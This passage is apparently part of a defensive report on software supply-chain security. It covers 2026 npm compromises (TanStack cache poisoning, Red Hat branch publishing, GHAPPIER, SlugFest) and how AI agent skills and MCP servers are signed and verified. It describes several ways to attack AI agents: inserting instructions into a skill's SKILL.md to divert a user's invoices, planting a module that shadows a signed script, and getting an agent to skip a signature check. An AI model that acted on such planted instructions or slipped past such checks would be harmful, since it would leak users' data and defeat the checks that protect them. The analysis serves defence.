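Few victims so far would have had this warning. Santos-Grueiro examined 1,654 npm packages that attackers compromised between April 2023 and September 2026, and 289 (17.5%) had provenance or a trusted publisher on an earlier release. The figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 6.5% to 43.9%, because two large campaigns account for about half of the 289. The share should rise as more projects adopt trusted publishing, unless attackers start adding provenance of their own. pnpm's rule flags 17 of the 41 reconstructed releases. Refusing to install anything less than a day old would have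 blocked 36, including both axios releases.

The rule also blocks legitimate releases. With the setting on, pnpm 10.29.3 could not install the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages, or 76 of 997 recently updated ones. One release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of those 16 failures. In June 2023, semver's maintainers fixed a security flaw in version 7.5.2, which had provenance. The next month, they published the same fix by hand as 6.3.1 for people still using the 6.x line. pnpm reports 6.3.1 as a possible takeover, and every package that depends on it also fails to install.

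Comparing releases only within the same line would let semver 6.3.1 through, but also the malicious axios 0.30.4. None of the variants that Santos-Grueiro tried could tell a recent fix published by hand from an attack, so a person has to look at the release and, if it is genuine, exempt that exact version. Of the repositories that use the setting, 994 exempt semver 6.3.1 this way. Exempting whole packages, as 290 repositories do, is riskier. A user who had exempted all of axios after pnpm blocked 0.30.3 would have received 0.30.4.

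A checker can also compare the signer's identity from one release to the next, but it must choose which parts to compare. Sigstore certificates for GitHub workflows include the branch or tag, which often changes with each release. In Santos-Grueiro's samples, comparing the full identity raised an alert for 125 of 165 packages. Leaving out the branch or tag reduced that to 23. For most projects, it makes sense to require the same repository and workflow file and to accept any tag.

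Publishers can prevent many of these false alarms by sending every release through the same workflow, including fixes for old versions. Of 188 npm and PyPI packages whose stable releases had carried provenance or an attestation, 19 later had a stable release without it. In April 2026, the maintainers of uuid, another JavaScript package, published a security fix by hand as version 13.0.1, which pnpm blocked. Five days later they released the fix again through their trusted publisher as 13.0.2, and pnpm accepted it.

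## How can a malicious package carry valid provenance?

The axios attackers bypassed the project's release workflow, which left their packages without provenance. On 11 May 2026, another attacker got malicious code into a running release workflow at TanStack, a project that makes libraries for web applications. Within six minutes, npm accepted 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, all with valid provenance. One of the packages, react-router, had about 12.7 million downloads a week (NewMaxx, 2026, *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*).

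The provenance named TanStack's real repository and release workflow, and its main branch. SLSA calls the attestations "indistinguishable from attestations on legitimate packages". A user who checked them against the correct expectations would still have installed the malware.

### How the attacker got into the release workflow

In TanStack's *Postmortem*, which came out the same day, Tanner Linsley attributes the attack to three weaknesses that the attacker had to combine.

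The first was a workflow that ran strangers' code with the repository's privileges. On GitHub, anyone can copy a public repository, change the copy, and propose the change to the maintainers in a pull request. TanStack's main test workflow waited for a maintainer's approval before running code from a pull request. Another workflow, which measured how a change affected package size, used the `pull_request_target` trigger. That trigger needs no approval and runs in the context of the main repository. It is safe for jobs such as labelling a pull request, but TanStack's workflow built the proposed code.

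The workflow's author had seen the danger and meant the job to have read-only permissions. The second weakness was that those permissions don't cover GitHub's cache, where workflows keep downloaded packages for later runs. The attacker's code put altered files into the cache, in a place where the release workflow would look for them. The attacker then removed all the changes from the pull request and closed it.

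The altered files sat in the cache for almost eight hours. At 19:15 UTC, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the files and ran the attacker's code. That code exploited the third weakness to obtain the job's identity token, then used the token to upload packages to npm through TanStack's trusted publishing. A second merge a minute later started another run, which uploaded a second set.

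The workflow skipped its own publishing step because the attacker's code had broken TanStack's tests, and both runs ended in failure after npm had already accepted the packages. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a copy of TanStack's security advisory, states that the attacker did not modify the release workflow. The provenance was therefore accurate, since GitHub had run that workflow file, from that commit, on its own machine, but neither the file nor the commit determined what was in the cache.

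When somebody installed an affected package, the malware searched their machine for cloud, GitHub and npm credentials. It also looked for other packages the victim maintained and published infected versions of them. By 12 May, trackers had counted at least 169 infected packages on npm and PyPI, including some from Mistral AI and the automation company UiPath (NewMaxx). The TanStack packages also led to a ransom incident at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. In its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the company reports that the attackers reached its GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

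TanStack had no alerts on its own releases and learned of the attack from an outside researcher at about 19:50. The maintainers could not withdraw most of the packages, because npm does not let publishers remove a version that other packages depend on. They had to wait for npm's staff, and TanStack says people could still install the malware for hours longer as a result.

### Level 2 or Level 3?

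SLSA's developers correctly say that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Build Level 2. Several reports said that the packages had valid Level 3 attestations, which would mean the attacker had defeated the strongest guarantee in SLSA's Build track. But the reports could not have found the level in the attestations, because provenance identifies only the builder and the checker assigns the level. TanStack's provenance identified the builder as GitHub's ordinary hosted machine, where the build steps could reach the identity used for signing.

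The confusion continued after the correction. In June, Tech Times' *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised, 57 More Follow* (2026) still explained a similar attack as a limit of Build Level 3 attestations.

According to SLSA, the attack violated three of the isolation rules for Level 3. The poisoned cache violated two of them, because one build put false entries into a cache that another build used, and it influenced the environment of a later build. The exposed token violated the rule that a build must not reach the platform's secrets. The workflow that ran strangers' code violated no rule, because SLSA does not cover how a project triggers its workflows or what permissions it gives them.

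SLSA's developers also argue that a platform with real Level 3 isolation would have blocked this route. That is true by definition, since such isolation would have kept the altered files out of the release job. On GitHub, however, adopting the shared workflow that projects usually use to reach Level 3 would not have been enough, because all the workflows in a repository could share a cache. If the shared workflow had loaded the same poisoned files from that cache, it would have built a malicious package and signed accurate provenance for it, even though the signing key was safe. SLSA's advice is to use a builder that isolates caches as well as the signing identity, but a publisher could easily isolate only one and believe they had isolated both.

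Isolating the signing job also doesn't control who can upload packages. If TanStack had signed its provenance in a well-isolated job but left permission to publish in the job that ran the poisoned files, the attacker could still have uploaded packages, but without Level 3 provenance. Users who refused anything below Level 3 would have been protected, but the previous section suggests there are very few of them.

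SLSA's developers concede that once an attacker's code runs inside a trusted workflow, no policy on the resulting attestation can remedy the compromise, because "the evidence is accurate, but the build was not what the producer intended". If the TanStack attacker had taken over a package that the release workflow normally installs, they could have run the same code in the same job without poisoning any cache, and Level 3 isolation would not have helped.

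The reply successfully defends the specification. TanStack's builds did not have Level 3 isolation, so the TanStack attack is not evidence that such isolation fails. But Level 3 protects against a pipeline being hijacked from a neighbouring build, and later attackers mostly gained access by other means.

### Attackers who can push to the repository

On 1 June 2026, attackers published malicious versions of 32 packages in Red Hat's npm namespace for its cloud services. Tech Times reports that the attackers had compromised one employee's GitHub account, and that Red Hat said the attack affected none of its official products. How they got the account's credentials is unconfirmed, but BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) suggests that malware on the employee's computer is the most plausible explanation.

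Red Hat had protected the main branch of its repositories by requiring review for every push. The attackers instead pushed a counterfeit release workflow to new branches, most of which existed for about a minute or less, and published from there. npm's trusted publishing checks the repository and the workflow's file name, but not the branch. It can also require a specific GitHub "environment", a named group of settings that can restrict which branches may use it. PyPI uses the same model. BoostSecurity infers from the attackers' success that Red Hat had not required an environment.

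The provenance was valid and accurate here too, but it contained a clue that TanStack's lacked, the name of the throwaway branch. Sigstore's log still shows that name, although npm has removed the packages. A checker that accepted only the main branch or a version tag would have rejected the packages. This qualifies the advice to accept any branch or tag when comparing a release with earlier ones. A checker can instead allow a pattern, such as tags that begin with "v". The publisher must also protect those tags, because otherwise an attacker who can push a branch can also push a matching tag.

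Later that day, the attackers used the same account to add files to ordinary working branches. The files would run malicious code when a developer opened the branch in a code editor or a coding agent such as Claude Code. This attack didn't involve a package, so neither provenance nor npm's removal of the malicious versions could stop it.

Attackers used a similar method on dforge-mcp, an MCP server distributed through npm. CloudSEK, a security company, named the malware GHAPPIER. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* that somebody used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes on 9 September. The account could push directly to the main branch, so the attacker changed the release workflow there and let it publish. The provenance names the main branch and the attacker's commit, so a check on the branch would have passed. `npm audit signatures`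 would also have passed.

The malicious version was the latest release for less than 36 minutes. Its code ran when somebody started the server, not during installation, so blocking installation scripts would not have stopped it. CloudSEK found no flaw in GitHub, npm or the package itself, and described every step as "an authorised action taken with a stolen key". When CloudSEK published its findings on 20 September, the maintainer had not issued an advisory.

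The attackers in both cases had valid credentials and started genuine builds, so SLSA's Build track would not have stopped them, but its Source track could have. Two-person review would have stopped the GHAPPIER attacker from changing the main branch alone, if the project had a second person. Red Hat already required review on its main branch, and a user who required source attestations for that process would have rejected a commit from a branch that didn't follow it. But the Source track is only a year old, so few users can require such attestations yet.

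Between these two attacks, attackers compromised OpenAPI React Query Codegen, a tool that generates code for web requests. They published ten malicious versions on 28 August, all with valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). The CyberSec Guru, a security blog, traces the attack to a stranger's pull request and a workflow that starts when somebody writes a comment. If that account is right, the project made the same kind of mistake TanStack had made three months earlier, but with a different workflow trigger.

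### SlugFest

SlugFest, a flaw Bloom Security found in npm's trusted publishing, would have let an attacker obtain valid provenance without hijacking anything. npm identified a publisher's repository by its name rather than by the permanent number GitHub assigns to it. If example-org renamed its account, a stranger could register the old name, create a new example-org/skills repository, and publish to any npm package that still listed example-org/skills as a trusted publisher.

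Bloom found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages, with over 10 million downloads in total, according to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026), a contributed article based on the company's research. Bloom also says it blocked a customer's AI agent from installing one of them. GitHub, which owns npm, fixed the flaw on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported it.

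GitHub should have found this weakness sooner. In April, GitHub (2026) had described the same weakness in the identity tokens that workflows present to cloud providers such as AWS. It added permanent owner and repository numbers to those tokens and made the new format automatic for repositories created after 18 June, but npm continued to rely on names until October.

A checker that compares names would have accepted the stranger's package, because its provenance would correctly list the repository as example-org/skills. Sigstore's certificates for GitHub workflows also contain the permanent numbers, so expectations for a package can include them. They are worth including for skills that people install by repository name, because a name looks the same after it changes owners.

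### What would have stopped these releases

The remedies differ in which attacks they cover. The table leaves out OpenAPI React Query Codegen, for which the public evidence is thin.

| Remedy | TanStack | Red Hat | GHAPPIER | A recycled name, as in SlugFest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build platform with full Level 3 isolation | Yes | No | No | No |
| Checker that accepts only release branches or tags | No | Yes, if the attacker could not create a matching one | No | No |
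| Rebuild from the commit in the provenance | Yes, if clean builds normally match | Probably not, because the commit was malicious | Probably not, because the commit was malicious | No |
| Source attestations showing two-person review | No | Yes | Yes, if the project had two people | Only if the checker noticed that the repository was new |
| Maintainer's approval of each release on npm | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the attacker also controlled the npm account | Yes |

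SLSA describes two ways to use independent rebuilds, one of which is to compare the rebuilt package with the original. TanStack's malicious file was not in the commit named in the provenance, so a rebuild on another platform would not have contained it, and the two packages would have differed. A mismatch is a useful warning only if rebuilds of untampered packages usually match the originals, and the rebuilds by Solarin and colleagues suggest that many do not.

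The other way is to install the rebuilder's copy instead of the original. This works even when builds are not reproducible, because the rebuilder doesn't use the project's cache or release job. But users have to trust the rebuilder's platform and wait for its copy.

SLSA's developers also recommend an alert whenever a package appears from a workflow run that failed. In TanStack's case, the first set of packages reached npm at 19:20:39, and the run failed eight seconds later. An automatic alert could have gone out before the second set appeared at 19:26, and about half an hour before the outside researcher's report. The SLSA developers' estimate that an alert might have cut the exposure by hours is probably too high, since much of the delay came from waiting for npm to remove the packages.

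The alert would also have depended on the attacker's carelessness. TanStack lists the broken tests among the things it "got lucky on", and expects that an attacker who left the tests working could have published unnoticed for hours longer. After GHAPPIER, CloudSEK recommended a more reliable alert, triggered by any change to the conditions that start a release workflow. In that attack, the change came 14 minutes before the workflow could publish. TanStack's attacker made no such change, so a project would want both alerts.

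Maintainer approval covers the most cases. Under npm's staged publishing, a release waits until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor, so a stolen workflow token is not enough to publish it. BoostSecurity concludes that this would have stopped the Red Hat attack. Since September, maintainers have had to wait for npm to finish scanning a staged release for malware before approving it, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

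Approval works best against releases that nobody expected, such as 84 versions from two failed runs. It is much weaker if the attacker alters a release the maintainer was about to make. Suppose example-org starts the release of invoice-reader 1.4.0, and malicious code in the workflow adds a sentence to SKILL.md before packing. The maintainer sees the right version at the right time with valid provenance. They will approve it unless they unpack the archive and compare it with the repository, or the scanner recognises the sentence as malicious. Staged publishing is also optional, and BoostSecurity expects few maintainers to turn it on.

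### What GitHub and npm changed in 2026

GitHub made several other changes after the TanStack attack. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) presents them as a way to disrupt common attack techniques and limit their effects. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) notes that many of them change defaults rather than add options. Changing defaults is the right approach, because TanStack's maintainers had not audited their use of `pull_request_target` even though its dangers had been public for years.

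The change most relevant to TanStack came on 26 June, when GitHub made the main branch's cache read-only for workflows that an outsider can trigger (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). This would have stopped the attack at its second step, and it applied to projects automatically. It doesn't meet Level 3, because build steps can still reach the job's identity token, and workflows that run on trusted events can still write to a cache that other workflows use.

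GitHub addressed the first step earlier, on 18 June, with a new version of checkout, the standard component that workflows use to fetch source code. By default, the new version blocks fetching a stranger's pull request in a workflow that runs with the repository's privileges. Maintainers can switch this protection off, and GitHub (2026) lists cases it does not cover, including workflows that fetch the code by other means or start from a comment. The attack on OpenAPI React Query Codegen apparently came through a comment ten weeks after the release.

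In July, GitHub also added the protection to older versions of checkout, but only for workflows set to use the newest release within a major version. Workflows that specify an exact version have to be upgraded. TanStack's vulnerable workflow specified version 6.0.2, so it would have kept fetching strangers' code. Specifying an exact version, or better still an exact commit, is good practice because it stops an attacker from slipping a malicious update into the workflow. But it also keeps out security fixes like this one, so careful projects need a tool that proposes upgrades.

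In its broadest change, GitHub announced that it would block `pull_request_target` by default in all public repositories from 2 December 2026. GitHub's guidance on the trigger exempts private repositories and those whose owners have set their own policy on triggers. The block protects projects whose maintainers never read security announcements, whichever version of checkout they use, but it does not cover comment triggers. GitHub now also holds some suspicious workflow runs until the repository's owner approves them, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*. An attacker who controls the owner's account could presumably approve the run.

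npm has done less about the weakness in the Red Hat case. Since September, a package can have several trusted publishers, each with its own repository, workflow and environment. This removes one reason to keep a long-lived token for a second release line, as axios did for its 0.x versions. But a publisher who wants to restrict releases to particular branches still has to set up an environment on GitHub and then name it on npm. Every additional trusted publisher is also another workflow that an attacker can try to hijack.

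TanStack went further than GitHub's defaults. It removed the dangerous trigger, turned off all its build caches and pinned every outside component in its workflows to an exact commit, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*. It also planned to scan its workflows automatically for mistakes and to name people responsible for changes to them. Turning off caches slows large builds, but it has no drawback for a skill such as invoice-reader. The release job only has to pack a few files into an archive, which example-org can do without loading a cache or installing packages.

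## How are AI skills and tool servers signed today?

Most skills still reach users unsigned. NVIDIA signs the skills in its own catalogue, while GitHub's skill installer records where a skill came from but doesn't sign that record. ClawHub, a public registry that held more than 67,000 skills at the end of May 2026, had not begun signing them. Users of MCP servers can check more, because a server can be an ordinary npm package or container image and carry the provenance available for those formats.

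### Does SLSA fit a skill?

SLSA's Build track protects the steps between source code and package, and a skill has almost none of these steps. Build provenance can still link the invoice-reader archive to a commit in example-org/skills, because SLSA allows a build that does nothing. But a stronger build platform adds less protection than it would for a large program, since a release job that only packs a few files runs no outside code that could attack it.

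An attacker is more likely to target the text in the repository. The Source track covers how people changed and reviewed that text, so a user can usually learn more from a skill's Source Level than from its Build Level.

The user still has to connect the approved text to the files on their disk. A source attestation identifies a commit. If the user has an archive, its build provenance identifies the commit it came from, but a folder copied straight from GitHub has no build provenance. SLSA also lets a source attestation include git's digest of the directory tree, which the user could compare with their copy. But that digest covers the whole repository, and people often install only one of several skills. A checker would then have to fetch the commit and look up the digest of the invoice-reader folder inside it.

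Two gaps in the Source track affect skills today. The platform that hosts the repository has to issue the summary attestation, and a revision without one counts as Source Level 0, however carefully people reviewed it. The specification also lists no summary value for Level 4, the only level that requires a second person to read SKILL.md. The list ends at SLSA_SOURCE_LEVEL_3, which looks like an oversight.

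Neither track covers packages that a skill's scripts fetch when they run. *AST02 — Supply Chain Compromise*, part of the OWASP foundation's security guidance on skills, describes a skill called "Summarize YouTube Videos" that imported a package named yutube-dl-core in place of a legitimate one. The skill looked clean, but the package installed a backdoor, so even perfect provenance for the skill would not have helped.

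OWASP recommends listing every package with its exact version and digest. This works particularly well in a signed skill because the signature covers the list. If example-org puts such a list in the invoice-reader directory, signing the skill also indirectly fixes the bytes of the PDF library. But the agent has to install from the list. If SKILL.md gives only the library's name, the agent may install whatever version the registry offers that day.

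### A signature for a whole directory

A signature normally covers one file, but an installed skill is a folder. NVIDIA uses the OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents OMS as a way to sign AI models, which also consist of many files, such as weights, settings and tokenizers. The signing program computes a digest for each file, lists the digests in a manifest and signs the manifest. It puts the signature in a separate file, so the publisher does not have to repackage or alter anything.

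Publishers using OMS can sign with a bare key, a certificate or Sigstore. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* warns that many organisations' security policies discourage self-signed certificates. Only signing with Sigstore adds an entry to its public log.

The signature file has the same layers as an ordinary attestation. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), which describes a signing tool that its developers still label as alpha, the file is a Sigstore bundle containing a DSSE envelope, which holds an in-toto statement. The statement lists each file's path and digest, and its predicate type identifies it as a model signature. It has no standard place for the repository, the commit or the build platform. An OMS signature therefore has the form of an attestation but conveys little more than a plain signature, which shows that the holder of a certain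 key signed these files.

### Verifying one of NVIDIA's skills

NVIDIA announced its verified skills in May 2026 and described the signing as a public experiment. "Verified" means NVIDIA has catalogued, scanned and signed the skill and documented it with a skill card, a file that lists the skill's owner, licence, dependencies and known risks. NVIDIA's product teams keep skills in their own repositories, and a daily sync copies them into a public catalogue on GitHub.

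The copying makes source attestations less useful here, because SLSA exempts trusted robots from two-person review, including bots that import code from another repository. A commit in the catalogue might therefore show only that a program copied the text. Evidence of who approved the text would have to come from the product team's repository.

NVIDIA scans and reviews agent skills before signing them. According to its *Agent Skill Trust Pipeline*, the signature is meant to show "whether what shipped is what was reviewed". The signature contains no record of that review, so users have to trust NVIDIA's process.

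NVIDIA's example is the skill for cuOpt, its route-planning software. The user copies the catalogue with git and downloads NVIDIA's root certificate. They then run `model_signing verify certificate` on the cuOpt folder, with one option that points to the signature file, skill.oms.sig, and another that points to the certificate. The program works through four steps:

1. It reads skill.oms.sig and confirms that the signer's certificate leads back to the root certificate the user supplied.
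2. It verifies the signature on the manifest.
3. It computes a fresh digest for each file in the folder, apart from the signature file.
4. It compares the paths and digests with those in the manifest and fails if they differ.

The root certificate is the user's root of trust, and NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* tells users to download it from the same GitHub repository as the skills. An attacker who controlled that repository could replace a skill, sign it with a new key and upload a matching certificate. Users who had kept the old certificate would notice, but a new user would see the check succeed. NVIDIA could close this gap by publishing the certificate's digest somewhere else.

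By default, the check fails if somebody has added a file since NVIDIA signed the folder. NVIDIA's documentation recommends this default for production use. But both sample commands in the company's announcement include the option `--ignore-unsigned-files`, which allows added files.

That option is dangerous even when every signed file is intact. Suppose extract_totals.py in invoice-reader uses Python's standard csv module to write the ledger. When Python runs a script, it looks for modules in the script's own folder before the standard library. An attacker who adds a malicious scripts/csv.py can therefore get it to run without changing SKILL.md or extract_totals.py.

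If example-org signed invoice-reader in the same way, the command should give these results with the tool's default settings:

| Change after signing | Strict check | With `--ignore-unsigned-files` |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody edits one word in SKILL.md | Fails | Fails |
| Somebody adds scripts/csv.py | Fails | Passes |
| Somebody adds a file under .github/ | Passes | Passes |
| Somebody substitutes the older 1.3.0 folder with its own signature | Passes | Passes |

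The third row follows from Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the code that computes the digests. By default it skips .git/, .github/, .gitattributes and .gitignore at the top of the folder. An agent following a signed SKILL.md will rarely have a reason to open them, so the risk is small, but a publisher should not keep anything the skill needs there. The code also stops with an error if it finds a symbolic link, a file that points to another location.

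The last row is more serious, because 1.3.0 might have a known flaw. The command has no option to specify the expected skill or version, so the check would also pass if someone put a different signed NVIDIA skill in the cuOpt folder. SLSA provenance avoids this if the checker compares the tag and repository with the ones it expects. A user of OMS has to check the name and version in the signed files by hand.

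### What gh skill records

GitHub released its `gh skill` command as a public preview in April 2026. When it installs a skill, it writes the repository, the tag or commit, and git's digest of the source folder into the structured data at the top of SKILL.md. In simplified form, the top of invoice-reader's file might look like this after installation:

```
---
name: invoice-reader
description: Reads suppliers' invoices and enters the amounts in a ledger
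repository: example-org/skills
ref: v1.4.0
tree digest: 5d0c71e2...
---
```

GitHub calls this "portable provenance" because it stays with the skill when somebody copies the folder to another project. It isn't provenance in SLSA's sense. The installer writes it on the user's machine, nobody signs it, and anyone can edit it. An attacker could add the sentence about the validation service to SKILL.md, leave the three new lines unchanged and pass the folder on. The altered skill would still appear to come from example-org/skills at v1.4.0. A careful user can use the lines to find the original and compare the two copies.

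Recomputing the digest of an installed skill would not show whether someone had tampered with it. The recorded digest describes the folder before the installer changed SKILL.md, so even an untampered copy would give a different result. `gh skill update` compares the recorded digest with the repository's current one to check whether the publisher has changed the skill itself or only its version number. Based on GitHub's description, this check would not detect changes made on the user's own disk.

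GitHub's other protections apply to the repository. When example-org publishes a skill, the publish command offers to make releases immutable, so that even an administrator can't change them later. It also checks whether the repository protects its tags, but publishers can ignore both suggestions. A user can pin invoice-reader to a tag or commit, and `gh skill update` will skip it.

If an attacker takes over a repository with immutable releases, pinning to a tag protects users only if that release was made before the takeover. GitHub calls users who pin this way "fully protected", but the attacker could still publish a malicious version 1.4.1, and new users would have no warning. Pinning also stops security fixes from arriving automatically. GitHub does not verify skills and recommends reading them first with `gh skill preview`.

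### Why the record conflicts with a signature

Installing a signed skill with `gh skill` probably makes its OMS signature fail verification. The manifest contains the digest of the publisher's SKILL.md, but the installer adds lines to that file, so the verifier computes a different digest. The `--ignore-unsigned-files` option does not help because SKILL.md is a signed file. NVIDIA's example avoids the problem by copying the catalogue with git, which adds nothing to the file.

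If a user verifies a clean copy and then installs the skill with GitHub's command, the agent loads files that differ slightly from the ones that passed the check. NVIDIA advises running the check on the final installed directory. A user who gets used to seeing failures there may also overlook a real one.

If the verifier ignored the installer's lines when computing the digest, those lines would be unsigned, and an attacker could write instructions there for the agent to read. It would be safer for the installer to keep its record outside the skill's folder. The strict check would reject a new file inside the folder.

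The same difficulty affects signatures stored in SKILL.md. A signature cannot cover the file that contains it unless the signer and verifier agree to leave out the signature field. OWASP suggests putting the signature in the file's general metadata until skill formats have a proper field for it. The signature would cover a "canonical digest", but OWASP does not define which bytes to leave out, so two tools that made different choices would reject each other's signatures. NVIDIA's approach is simpler because it stores the signature in a separate file.

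### ClawHub and the Agent Skills specification

The Agent Skills format has no dedicated signature field, so any signing scheme has to use a separate file or the general metadata. An agent can follow the specification completely without checking a signature. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and published the specification that December, according to *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class*, from George Washington University's open-source office (GW OSPO).

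ClawHub is the registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, includes a diagram of the registry's publishing process as of 31 May 2026. A skill is scanned and evaluated, receives a skill card and enters the catalogue. The diagram places signing after the skill card but marks it as "proposed, not yet implemented". Two of the six authors work for the OpenClaw Foundation, so the diagram is good evidence of the registry's position at that date.

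If ClawHub adds signing at that point, its signature would resemble NVIDIA's. It would show that the files are the ones the registry examined, but not necessarily where they came from. Publishers can link a skill to its source, but they can also upload a bundle directly, and the registry's signature would not connect that bundle to any repository.

Users can already install signing tools from ClawHub as skills. ClawHub's *Skillsign* page describes one that hashes the files in a skill's folder, signs the list of hashes with the user's own key and keeps a list of trusted authors on the user's machine. This could help a small group who know each other's keys. But the agent runs the check by following another skill's instructions, so anyone who can influence the agent might get it to skip the check. Skillsign also writes its results into the folder it has signed, so a strict OMS check would fail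 on the new files.

### MCP servers

The MCP Registry is a public list of servers that was in preview in March 2026. It stores a description of each server and a pointer to its package, which is hosted on npm, PyPI or another registry. It also checks whether publishers control the names they use.

Suppose example-org also offers an MCP server called invoice-tools. According to the project's description on pkg.go.dev, to list it as io.github.example-org/invoice-tools, someone must log in to GitHub as example-org or publish from a workflow in one of its repositories. A publisher who wants a name based on a web domain must prove control of the domain. These names are harder to imitate than skill names, which have no owner's prefix.

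The registry also checks that the package belongs to the listing. For an npm package, MCP Registry's *Package Types* requires package.json to contain the same server name as the listing. Without this rule, a stranger could list example-org's package as their own. But the name is not a signature and does not show which commit or build produced the package.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026) describes a flaw in how the MCP Registry checked container images. The registry asked another service for the image's label, but if that service replied that it had received too many requests, the registry accepted the listing without checking the label. Any logged-in publisher could therefore list an image they did not control under their own name. Through this flaw, they could misrepresent who made a server but could not change its code. Version 1.7.9 fixed it.

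The MCP Registry leaves security scanning to the package registries and to marketplaces that reuse its list. Provenance works the same way. If invoice-tools is an npm package, a user can check its npm provenance, but the limits already described still apply. For example, the compromised dforge-mcp server had valid npm provenance.

Stacklok, a software company, automates the check in ToolHive, its program for running MCP servers. Stacklok's *From unknown to verified* describes how ToolHive looks up a container image's signatures and attestations before running it, then compares the provenance with the source code and workflow expected for that image. If a server fails, ToolHive allows it, shows a warning or blocks it, depending on the user's policy. The process applies to servers in ToolHive's own registry. New users don't have to find out which repository a server should come from, but they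 have to trust Stacklok to have got it right.

None of these methods works for a server that runs on its provider's machines. The user's agent receives tool descriptions and results over the internet, but the user never gets a copy of the program, so they can't check its digest. The provider can change the program at any time, and even if it publishes provenance, that gives the user no evidence that the published version is the one running.

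### What OWASP and SkillFortify propose

OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a draft at version 0.5, recommends signing all published skills and rejecting any unsigned ones, which goes further than any system in use. Few users could follow that rule now, since it would exclude nearly everything on ClawHub. A company could apply it to a small internal catalogue after reviewing and signing the skills itself.

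The draft's sample code is weaker than its advice because the function that checks a skill verifies only one file. It could accept invoice-reader's signed SKILL.md and miss a change to extract_totals.py. OWASP's separate page on supply chains corrects this by requiring the signature to cover "every declared resource file". Undeclared files such as the malicious csv.py could still go unchecked, so NVIDIA's strict check on the whole directory is better.

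OWASP also recommends publicly logging each time a registry publishes, updates or deletes a skill. Its sample program requests the log entries from a server and searches them for the expected digest, but it does not verify a proof that the entries belong to a signed log. Whoever controls the server could therefore add the digest to the reply. Sigstore's method is safer because the checker verifies such a proof.

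A signature on a skill stays valid after researchers discover that the skill is harmful, and the skill may sit on a user's disk for months. OWASP's most useful advice is that the agent's software should check a revocation service each time it loads a skill. A registry could then withdraw one version by its digest, every skill signed with a stolen key, or everything from one publisher. The software may instead check a saved copy of the revocation list for a limited time. If it refuses to load the skill once that copy expires, an attacker who blocks the connection can delay a revocation only until then.

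Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, proposes SkillFortify, a system that analyses a skill's files before installation to determine whether the skill could access more than it declares. It also produces a trust score and a lockfile, which records the exact versions to install. On a test set of 540 skills that Bhardwaj assembled, SkillFortify raised no false alarms and missed 20 of the 270 malicious skills.

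SkillFortify does not sign anything yet. Bhardwaj postpones signing to a second version, though the lockfile has space for attestations and a signature raises a skill's trust score. Unlike a SLSA level, the score also accounts for dependencies, so an untrusted PDF library would lower invoice-reader's score.

Bhardwaj models SkillFortify's score on the single four-level scale that SLSA has abandoned, and puts formal verification of the skill at the top. No SLSA level involves formal verification, so a skill at SkillFortify's level 3 has not necessarily reached SLSA's Build Level 3 or Source Level 3.

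### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | What is signed | Who signs | Is the build recorded? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLSA build provenance for a packed skill | The archive's digest and the build details | Build platform | Yes | User or registry |
| SLSA source attestation | The commit and the controls on it | Platform that hosts the source | No | User |
| NVIDIA's verified skills | The digest of each file in the folder | NVIDIA | No | User or the user's build server |
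| `gh skill` | Nothing; the record in SKILL.md is unsigned | Nobody | No | `gh skill update` looks for new versions |
| ClawHub, May 2026 | Nothing | Nobody | No | Registry scans the skill |
| MCP Registry | Nothing of its own | Nobody; the package may have a signature elsewhere | Only if the package has provenance | Registry checks the publisher's name and the package's link to it |
| ToolHive | Container images and their provenance | The image's publisher or build workflow | Yes, if the image has provenance | ToolHive, before the server runs |
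| OWASP's proposal | SKILL.md and its declared files | Publisher | Not required | Installer, and the agent's software at each load |

Example-org could combine two of these methods by publishing the invoice-reader archive with build provenance and including an OMS signature inside it. Users would check the provenance when they download the archive. After unpacking it, they could no longer use the archive's digest to check the files, but they could check the signature at any time. The job would have to create the OMS signature before packing the archive, and users would have to install the skill without altering SKILL.md.

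ToolHive is the only system already in use that checks signatures automatically before anything runs. NVIDIA asks users to run a separate command to check them, and the coding assistants in Shan's trials never ran one.

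## What does a correct signature tell you about a malicious skill?

A correct signature on a malicious skill shows which account released it and that nobody has altered it since. It makes the skill more likely to be safe only if attackers find signatures harder to get than honest publishers do. Suppose that example-org itself wants its users' invoices, and that every agent checks attestations before loading a skill. The checks would still accept invoice-reader:

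1. The signature shows that whoever controlled example-org's signing identity signed exactly these bytes.
2. The provenance shows that GitHub built them from a particular commit in example-org/skills, using a particular workflow.
3. Neither contains anything about what example-org intends or what the skill will do to the person who runs it.
4. If example-org writes the sentence about the validation service itself, every value therefore matches the user's expectations.

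Adding a field for safety would not help, because an in-toto statement can carry any claim. If example-org signed a statement that invoice-reader is harmless, the signature would show only that example-org had made the claim. Kainan and Hershman point out that automated policies compare fields, so these policies cannot determine whether a code change meets a requirement written in prose. For the same reason, they cannot determine whether SKILL.md serves its user.

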